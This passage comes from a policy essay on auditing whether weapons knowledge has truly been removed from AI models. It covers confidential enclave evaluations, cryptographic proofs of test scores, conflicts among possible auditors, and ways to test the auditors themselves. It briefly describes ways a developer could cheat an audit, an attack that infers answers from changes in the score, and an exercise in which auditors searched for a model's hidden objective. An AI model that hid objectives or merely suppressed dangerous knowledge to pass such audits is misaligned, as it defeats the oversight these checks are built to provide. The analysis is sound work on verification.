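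The Cambridge design also lets customers check that they are using the audited model. Their copy also runs in an enclave, which compares the model's fingerprint with the one in the published audit and attaches an attestation to each reply. This could settle one of the doubts about the invented audit statement, but only if the refusals come from a filter outside the model. If the developer trained the model itself to refuse, the version without refusals has different weights from the customers' copy, and therefore a different fingerprint.

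In August 2026 Google DeepMind announced the first such test of a private commercial model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. Trask and colleagues report two evaluations, both using OpenMined's software. In one, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit, used prompts that no model had ever processed, from AILuminate, a safety benchmark by the industry consortium MLCommons. The prompts covered chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive hazards, as well as subjects such as cyberattacks and self-harm. In the other, Singapore's AI safety institute used its own private prompts about content that would be harmful in Singapore.

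Google couldn't see the prompts or the replies, and the evaluators couldn't see the model's weights. But in the AVERI test the replies themselves left the enclave, because AVERI's staff decrypted and graded them. In an audit of a model whose removal had failed, those replies could contain the dangerous knowledge. The auditor could keep them inside the enclave by using multiple-choice questions that a program can mark, or by putting an AI grader there. Trask and colleagues publish neither the scores nor the number of prompts, so the pilot provides no evidence about Gemini, but it is evidence that two organisations can agree to such a test.

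The protection was also incomplete. Some of Google's code was proprietary, and AVERI agreed to go ahead although not all of it was open to inspection. Outsiders can't rebuild some of the system software to check its fingerprint, and Google's own services signed and verified the attestation. The test also ran on Google's cloud. An enclave is supposed to protect its users from the cloud company, but here that company was also the developer under test. The arrangement probably protects well against prompts accidentally entering training data, and less well against a developer determined to cheat. The 2024 pilot used Microsoft's cloud, but a company might hesitate to put its best model on a competitor's machines, even in encrypted form.

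Flash Lite fitted on one chip with 80 GB of memory. The largest models need many chips, and Trask and colleagues leave that case for future work. The 2024 pilot's report warned that the timing of messages between chips in such a cluster could leak information about the model.

CAISI has also started to study these methods. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026) announced a research agreement in March on testing AI when the data, models or questions must stay confidential. It mentions national security as one possible reason for confidentiality, but the applications it names are workforce and productivity effects, and it doesn't report any test.

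### Proving the score mathematically

An auditor can get part of the benefit with much less work by using a commitment. Before the test, the auditor hashes the whole question file together with a long random number and publishes the hash. The developer does the same with the model's weights. Neither can later substitute another file, because its hash wouldn't match. Guessing, which works against Bricman's scheme, fails here because an attacker would have to guess the random number too. A vetted reviewer who receives the file and the number can confirm that the auditor fixed those questions in advance. But a commitment doesn't show that the auditor used those questions or reported the score honestly.

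A zero-knowledge proof can supply that link. It shows mathematically that a calculation gave a stated result, and anyone can check it without seeing the private inputs or trusting a chip manufacturer. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) shows how to apply such proofs to test scores. The developer runs a model with fixed, private weights on the test inputs, proves that each output came from those weights, and packages the proofs with the score.

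In their scheme the test inputs are public. A proof could hide the questions from readers, but whoever makes the proof normally needs both the questions and the weights, so either the auditor would have to share the questions or the developer would have to share the weights. To avoid this, they could make the proof inside an enclave or use secure multi-party computation, in which several parties calculate a result without showing each other their inputs. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems* (2025) describes OpenMined's system as drawing on all three technologies. Combining them would require more computation, and proofs already require a lot.

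The cost has been falling quickly:

- *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) reports that one system took between 104 and 526 seconds to prove a run of just 16 tokens, depending on the size of the GPT-2 model, on 32 processor threads.
- EZKL, from the company whose staff worked with South, could handle a layer width of 512 but ran out of memory on a 64 GB machine beyond that, according to *NanoZK* (2026). Even the smallest GPT-2 has layers 768 wide.
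- The zkLLM system took 388.3 seconds to prove one run of a Llama model with 7 billion parameters, as *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports. At that rate, separate proofs for 400 questions would take 43 hours.
- *Sable* (2026) describes a system that needs 0.48 to 0.75 trillionths of a second per parameter and token on a model with 32 billion parameters. That is 40 to 64 times less than zkLLM, partly because of faster hardware.

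At *Sable*'s rate, 400 questions of 200 tokens each would take roughly 20 to 32 minutes on the same model. But its proofs don't yet hide the weights. FlashProve, which *Sable* uses for comparison, does hide them and takes a similar time per active parameter (one the model uses for a given token) on a much larger model. If that rate held for a model with 100 billion active parameters, the same test would take about 75 minutes. The developer would also have to commit to the weights in a form the proof system can use. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports 124 to 142 seconds per billion parameters for this, or about half an hour for a model with 13 billion.

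These figures suggest that the computing needed for a proof may soon stop being the main obstacle. But they are for individual runs or stretches of text, and it isn't clear that anyone has proved a complete test score for a model this large.

*Towards Verifiable AI* proposes a method that needs less computation because it checks one path through the model instead of the whole calculation. Preparation takes a few thousandths of a second, but each check reveals the weights along the path it tests. A developer who refuses to hand over the model may not accept even a small disclosure, particularly if many people can request checks.

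### Valid proofs of bad tests

Neither an enclave nor a proof can show that the questions were good or the answer key correct. If the pottery's key said 870 °C by mistake, a model that correctly answered 780 °C would score zero, and a proof of that score would be valid. Specialists still have to check both. If the auditor commits to the file after their review, the specialists can at least be sure nobody changed it before the test. When people grade the model's answers outside the enclave, as AVERI's staff did, the attestation covers the answers but not the grades.

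An auditor might also run several tests and publish only the most favourable result. Schnabl and colleagues have the enclave record each result in a public log. The log would expose repeated attempts if the auditor had to use it for every run, but it couldn't reveal tests done outside the enclave.

The score can also leak information. A whole-number score on 400 questions has 401 possible values, so it carries less than nine bits, about as much as a single letter of text. Releasing one score is harmless, but repeated scores reveal more. If someone changes one question and runs the test again, the difference in scores can show whether the model knew the answer to the original. Bricman describes a similar attack, in which someone who sees only the number of right answers changes one answer and checks whether the number falls. The auditor can limit the number of runs, round the published score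 or add a little random noise, though rounding and noise would make a small amount of remaining knowledge harder to detect.

### Could classified questions go into a commercial enclave?

Isaac, Messing and Lum write in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (2026) that the method becomes particularly important for highly sensitive tests, such as those by government bodies. The pilots used unclassified prompts, though. A commercial enclave would need government accreditation to handle secret ones, and encryption alone wouldn't be enough to get it. Each question must also be unencrypted inside the chip while the model processes it, so a hardware flaw could expose it on a machine outside government control. NNSA and Anthropic avoided this problem by using artificial prompts for the nuclear classifier.

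Publishing hashed answers would be no better, because anyone could use the hashes to confirm a correct guess, and people with access to Restricted Data must not provide that confirmation.

It would probably be easier to put the enclave in the government's secure facility. The developer could send in an encrypted model, and the enclave would protect the weights from government staff while the questions stayed in the building. The developer would have to see the attestation before releasing the key to the model, so officials would have to let a signed message out of a classified system. They would also want to inspect the developer's code, since it would be handling Restricted Data. If they classified the score, the developer couldn't publish it, even with a sound proof.

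## Who can credibly verify removal

Secure enclaves and cryptographic proofs cannot establish that the people who wrote the questions and announced the score are trustworthy, so readers who will never see the questions have to decide which organisation to believe.

### Four criteria

A verifier needs expertise in the relevant type of weapon. A team that can judge answers about virology may be useless on nuclear weapons design, and experience in testing AI models doesn't substitute for expertise in either field. The verifier also needs lawful access to the test material, which for nuclear design means clearances and an approved building. It should be independent of the developer, who wants a clean result, and of politicians, who may want a company to pass or fail for reasons unrelated to the model. Someone else must be able to check the verifier's work, since even an honest expert can write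 a wrong answer key. The checker could be a vetted reviewer who never publishes anything.

| Verifier | Weapons expertise | Lawful access | Independence | Openness to checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Some biology and chemistry, little nuclear design | The whole model, but no secret questions | Judges its own product | Decides what to publish |
| Paid firms and non-profits | Strong in biology | Unclassified material, and whatever the developer provides | Often paid by the developer | Good if the contract allows it |
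| National laboratories | Strongest in nuclear design | Classified and unclassified | Free of the developer, but under political control | Cleared reviewers only |
| Government AI institutes | Partly borrowed | Models without safeguards, some classified work | Depends on the government of the day | Good if officials allow it |
| Security agencies | Strong in cyber operations and intelligence, mostly borrowed in weapons design | Very broad | Under political control, and sometimes a customer | Weakest |

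None of the five organisations meets all four criteria. Those with the most access to secrets are the least able to disclose how they reached their conclusions, so the realistic options are combinations of organisations.

### Developers and the firms they pay

The developer knows its model best. It has the training data, can build the comparison model, and can run recovery tests without sending dangerous weights to anyone. Its tests are useful for finding failures, and a developer that reports a failed removal is probably telling the truth, but a reported success is weaker evidence. For nuclear design, the developer can't fully evaluate removal by itself, even for its own purposes. Anthropic's *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public private partnership* acknowledges that secrecy makes these risks challenging for a private company to evaluate alone.

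Hiring an outside firm helps, but the developer still controls the arrangement. SecureBio refuses payment that depends on results, which rules out the most direct conflict of interest. But a firm that hopes for repeat business can still guess which results its clients dislike, and a developer could hire someone else after a harsh audit. La Nación's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, an Associated Press story, reports that the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have promoted independent evaluators, but the companies can limit the evaluators' access and do without their evaluations.

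Good evidence from pollution auditing suggests that how auditors are paid affects what they report. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. Economists working with the state regulator ran an experiment in which they randomly assigned auditors to some factories, paid those auditors from a central fund, and rechecked some of their readings. Those auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit. AI companies could pay into a similar fund, but so few people can judge advanced virology answers that a random draw might often pick someone who already works for the company.

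### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

National laboratories don't depend on a developer's fees, and those of the National Nuclear Security Administration are the obvious place to test a model for knowledge of nuclear weapons design. But they work for a government that may be in a dispute with the company whose model they are testing.

In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Defense Department use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. President Trump told federal agencies to phase out the company's technology within six months, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a "supply chain risk". The rule behind that designation was designed for threats from foreign adversaries, such as sabotage of a system (Fortune, *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026). Anthropic sued, and Croxton reported in late September that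 it had lost (*Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'*, 2026).

It is unclear whether this interrupted NNSA's testing of Claude. *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* (Salem, 2026) quotes an agency spokesperson who said in March that the Energy Department was reviewing "all existing contracts and uses of Anthropic technology", but didn't say whether a safety test counted as a use. It would be odd if it did, because stopping the tests would leave the government knowing less about a model it claimed not to trust. The department doesn't seem to have announced the outcome of the review. In September, *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026) reported that many federal agencies were still using Claude in some capacity, which makes a complete break less likely but doesn't show what NNSA did.

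The dispute may have affected CAISI more directly. In April, the White House asked its head, a former Anthropic researcher, to resign after only a few days in the job. Some unnamed officials thought the feud was the reason, according to the Wall Street Journal story in Hindustan Times, but the White House did not give that explanation.

Meanwhile, another part of the Defense Department, the National Security Agency (NSA), wanted the company's models. The Decoder's *Anthropic may keep supplying Claude to the NSA*, citing the New York Times, reports that the White House chief of staff let Anthropic keep supplying the agency because the company's Mythos model could run on the older chips in the NSA's classified networks.

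Suppose NNSA had announced in March that Claude still contained weapons knowledge that Anthropic said it had removed. The finding might have been sound, but outsiders couldn't have distinguished it from retaliation. If NNSA had instead announced that the knowledge was gone, people would have suspected bias in Anthropic's favor once they knew that a security agency needed the product. The dispute gave outsiders less reason to believe the laboratories' scientists, even though the scientists were as competent as before. A record that independent cleared reviewers could inspect would have restored some of that credibility.

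### CAISI's independence

CAISI looked like the best compromise because it is civilian, receives models without safeguards, can call on colleagues with security clearances in other agencies, and used to publish. Since spring 2026, its position has weakened in nearly every respect except access to models.

Chris Fall took over after the April dismissal and resigned in July after three months. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reported that Arvind Raman, the director of CAISI's parent institute, would stand in for him. Raman was still doing both jobs in November. In October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, citing The Information, reported a plan to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director.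 A Commerce Department official said the Commerce Secretary had invited the two men six months earlier, at about the time of the first director's removal, to co-manage CAISI.

Two former officials who wanted to protect current staff disclosed the staff's informal reporting to a White House office, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), the same Associated Press story that La Nación carried. An informal reporting line is arguably worse than a formal one because it leaves less of a record. If a White House official asked CAISI to soften a finding about a company's biology safeguards, there might be no order for Congress or a court to obtain.

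Nobody quoted in these accounts alleges that CAISI has changed a result. Critics fear that it could, and the halt to CAISI's public reports makes it hard to find out. Others argue that moving closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and money. A White House official told The Information that poor coordination with the Commerce Department prompted the move. That is plausible, since an agency that finds a dangerous model needs someone with authority to listen.

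A larger budget would make CAISI a more competent tester. It receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of what UK AISI gets, so it has to borrow many of its specialists and private tests, partly from organisations that also work for developers. UK AISI can afford to build more of its own expertise. But both belong to governments that want AI companies to invest, and a larger budget does not protect a tester from political pressure.

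CAISI was not fully independent before 2026 either. When the Commerce Department renamed it in 2025, the department made it "industry's primary point of contact" and told it to guard against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology (Oduro, 2025, *Shaping AI Standards to Protect America's Most Vulnerable*). It is awkward for an office that promotes an industry abroad to announce that one of that industry's leading products is dangerous. The Congressional Research Service notes that the earlier testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI didn't provide for public transparency and left out other developers. OpenAI has since lobbied for CAISI to get more resources and responsibilities, perhaps out of public spirit and perhaps also because it prefers a tester it knows to an unfamiliar security agency.

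To audit removal credibly, CAISI would need to be able to say in public that a politically favoured company had failed, or that a disfavoured one had passed. Outsiders currently have little reason to think it could. Congress could change that by giving the director a fixed term, funding the centre separately, and requiring it to publish at least the verdict and any disagreement among its experts.

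### Separating the author of a secret standard from its judge

Another remedy is to separate standard-setting from verification. Under Executive Order 14409, the NSA helps write the classified cyber tests and decides which models cross the threshold. *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), a Federation of American Scientists memo by Mingyan (Iris) Liu, objects that this gives one agency both roles, with no qualified outsider to catch errors. The NSA shares the test-writing with the Treasury and the Department of Homeland Security, but it makes the final decision.

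The agency could err by delaying a harmless model at great cost or by letting a dangerous one through. Liu adds that developers can't see the tests or check that the agency applies them equally to every company, so they have less reason to join a voluntary scheme.

Her solution is to bring in federally funded research and development centres. These are research institutions, usually run by universities or non-profits, that work mainly for one government sponsor under contracts restricting outside work. She names four that do classified work for the agencies involved, including MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. The longer text in Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* (2026) gives the procedure:

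1. The agencies write the classified tests.
2. A developer volunteers a model, the Defense Department assigns a centre, and the developer gives the centre access.
3. The centre runs the tests in an isolated environment and keeps the full logs and code.
4. It reports that the model exceeds the threshold, doesn't exceed it, or that the result is undetermined.
5. The NSA's director makes the decision with that report in hand.

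She suggests planning for $30 million to $75 million in the first year and $20 million to $50 million a year afterwards. Even the low first-year figure is three times CAISI's annual budget.

The memo concerns cyber tests, but its objection is stronger for weapons knowledge. If a classified cyber test gives a wrong result for a model, hackers or security researchers may well expose the mistake after release, but nobody outside government can lawfully discover that NNSA's reference answer about a weapon was wrong. The "undetermined" verdict would be particularly useful in a removal audit, because failing to find the knowledge often doesn't settle whether it is gone.

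The memo's choice of centres doesn't carry over as easily, because its four centres have records in computing and cybersecurity, while an auditor of nuclear knowledge needs people who understand weapons design. Los Alamos and Livermore, the two laboratories that design American nuclear warheads, are also federally funded research centres, and they already review each other's weapons work. One could write the questions, and the other could run the audit and challenge the answer key. For biology, the Department of Homeland Security sponsors a biodefence research centre, and university specialists could check that centre's work because most of the material is unclassified.

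Dividing the work this way would guard better against honest mistakes than against political pressure. Los Alamos and Livermore answer to NNSA, and the centres in the memo depend on the Defense Department for their income. When Hegseth announced the action against Anthropic, he said that no contractor or partner of the military could do any commercial business with the company. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that the formal notice covered only the use of Claude as a direct part of military contracts. An audit also may not count as commercial business. Still, a centre that depends on Pentagon money might have hesitated to accept Claude for testing.

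Liu also leaves the final decision with the NSA, as in FedRAMP, the federal programme in which accredited assessors examine cloud services and agency officials then decide whether to accept the risk. If the NSA overruled a centre, nobody outside would know, but it could publish how often it did so without exposing hazardous information. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* proposes a new centre under the Commerce Department that could pay competitive salaries and would have no commercial interests. It would have more expertise than CAISI, but it would answer to the department that invited White House officials to co-manage CAISI.

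### The case for leaving it to the security agencies

There are serious arguments for leaving verification entirely to the security agencies. They can compare a model's answers with what they know about foreign weapons programmes to tell which gaps in an adversary's knowledge the model might fill. A university virologist can tell whether an answer is correct, but not whether a particular hostile group is stuck on that step. Leaving the work to the agencies would also mean that fewer people see the test questions. The agencies can act quickly on a bad result, and they would bear much of the blame if a model they had passed helped someone build a weapon.

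These arguments are strongest for nuclear weapons design, where the alternative is often no competent test. They are weaker for biology, where many of the best specialists work in universities and hospitals and have no clearance. A security agency that wrote its own virology test would probably have to hire the same people as SecureBio, and would then forbid them to discuss the test with colleagues who might notice a mistake.

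The threat of blame is also a poor safeguard when the test is secret, because an agency that wrongly passed a model could say that its test had covered something else. Tech Policy Press' *Five questions the US government should answer* suggests that officials keep their classified tests private but publish the thresholds that trigger a review, as export controls do for processor speeds. An agency verifying removal could similarly publish its pass mark in advance, which would make it harder to change the standard after seeing whose model had failed.

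### Why most regulators can't repeat a nuclear test

Most of the world's regulators can't repeat a test of an AI model's nuclear knowledge, though repeating the experiment is how scientists usually check a surprising result. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, the five recognised nuclear-armed states (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China) promise not to help any other state make or acquire nuclear weapons, and the other parties promise not to seek or receive such help. The treaty doesn't mention AI tests, but a file of weapons-design questions with expert answers would be hard to distinguish from such help. American law also forbids sending Restricted Data abroad without a specific agreement.

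Britain has had an agreement with the United States to share nuclear weapons information since 1958, and it has its own weapons designers, so it could in principle repeat an American test of whether a model retains nuclear weapons knowledge. Japan, Germany and Brazil couldn't, and neither could an international AI agency staffed from all the members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The treaty allows a nuclear-armed state to share the test's result, but the other government would have to trust it, even when the tester and the developer come from the same country.

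Arms-control specialists have worked on a similar problem. From 2007 Britain and Norway studied how inspectors from a country without nuclear weapons could confirm that another country was dismantling a warhead. They built an instrument that measured a radioactive source behind a barrier and showed only a green or a red light. Both sides could inspect the design beforehand, so the inspectors had some reason to trust the light without seeing the measurement. In an AI audit, foreign observers could likewise inspect the testing software and see only a pass or a fail, but they would still have to trust that the test questions were good.

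### How the EU AI Office gets its experts

The European Union has the widest legal powers over advanced models but very little weapons expertise of its own. Its AI Act lets the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, demand access to a model and appoint independent experts to evaluate it. The experts can come from a scientific panel of up to 60 people, who must be independent of AI companies. In 2025 the office also invited bids for about €9 million of technical help with AI safety. One of the six contracts covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

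This could produce a more credible verifier for biology than CAISI is now, because a company can't refuse the evaluation and no single national government directs the office. The weak point is that the contractors best qualified to bid may also earn money from the developers, so the office would have to ask them to disclose their clients and avoid assigning them those clients' models.

The money doesn't help much with nuclear design. The Commission's own nuclear laboratories specialise in safety, safeguards and identifying smuggled material. France is the only EU member with nuclear weapons, and it could hardly share design secrets with an office that also serves the other 26. The AI Office can test what a model knows about civilian nuclear science and ask the developer what NNSA concluded.

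### Accrediting auditors

Governments that can't or won't do the auditing themselves can still decide who is fit to do it, and several proposals from 2025 and 2026 would help with that. A California bill from Senator Jerry McNerney would have let the state approve private bodies to certify AI developers, and certified developers would have gained some protection in lawsuits. The British government's 2025 plan for the AI assurance industry would start with a code of ethics and a description of the skills auditors need, because the government thought the technical standards too immature for accreditation. AVERI, the non-profit that graded Gemini's answers in Google's enclave pilot, has proposed four levels of assurance. At higher levels, the auditor relies less on the company's word. In Congress, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026 would introduce independent audits of the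 most advanced systems, according to Tech Policy Press.

FedRAMP's accreditation scheme, which Liu's memo treats as a model that works, separates the assessor from the official who decides. But the cloud company normally hires and pays the assessor, the arrangement that produced false readings in Gujarat. An accreditation scheme for removal audits should therefore regulate payment as well as qualifications.

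A licensing body should not only review an auditor's paperwork but also test the auditor on models in which it already knows whether the weapons knowledge is absent or merely suppressed. An auditor can have qualified staff, locked cabinets and a written procedure and still confuse the two, and the licensing body can find that out only through such a test.

### Testing the testers

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the convention banning those weapons, tests laboratories before relying on them to find traces of chemical agents in soil or water samples. It sends candidates samples whose contents it knows but doesn't disclose, and gives them about two weeks to report. A laboratory must do well three times in a row to be designated, and must keep taking the tests to stay designated. A laboratory that reports a relevant chemical that isn't present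 fails the round, because such a mistake in a real case could lead to a false accusation against a country.

To test AI auditors, a standards body could prepare ten models, train five of them so that they never learn a certain subject, and teach it to the other five before suppressing it. The auditor would know that five models retain the knowledge, but not which five. There are 10! / (5! × 5!), or 252, ways to choose five models from ten, so an auditor who guessed would have a 1 in 252 chance of picking the right five. Getting four of the five right would be weaker evidence of skill, because guessing does at least that well about 10% of the time (26 of the 252 choices).

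A harder version of the test wouldn't tell auditors how many models retained the knowledge. Someone guessing would get all ten models right once in 1,024 tries on average, but a good auditor who was right about each model 90% of the time would get all ten right only 35% of the time. If the standards body allowed one mistake, that auditor would pass 74% of the time and the guesser about 1%. It might allow only one kind of mistake. The OPCW is strictest about false alarms, but in a removal audit the worse error is to declare a model clean when it isn't.

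The standards body could use a harmless subject, such as the pottery's red glaze. Nobody would then need a clearance, and governments that can't share weapons secrets could all set the same test. Anthropic ran a comparable exercise in 2025, when it trained a model with a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. Three teams succeeded, but the fourth, which could only question the model and had no access to its weights or training data, did not. A standards body could use such exercises to find out both how good an auditor is and how much access an auditor needs.

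A glaze test measures an auditor's skill at detecting suppressed knowledge, not the auditor's own knowledge of weapons. An auditor who passed it would still need specialists to write the questions for a real audit, and might do worse on biology, where a model can work out an answer from related science. For vetted auditors, the standards body could prepare a second set of models using restricted virology material. It couldn't use the filtered and unfiltered models that O'Brien and colleagues released, because an auditor could recognise them.

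People also try harder when they know they are being tested. The most revealing check would therefore be to send an auditor what looks like an ordinary commission, but with an untreated model presented as treated. This would need the standards body's agreement and the developer's help. A firm that passed the model would have shown that it couldn't detect the knowledge or didn't want to report it, and either would be a reason to withdraw its accreditation.
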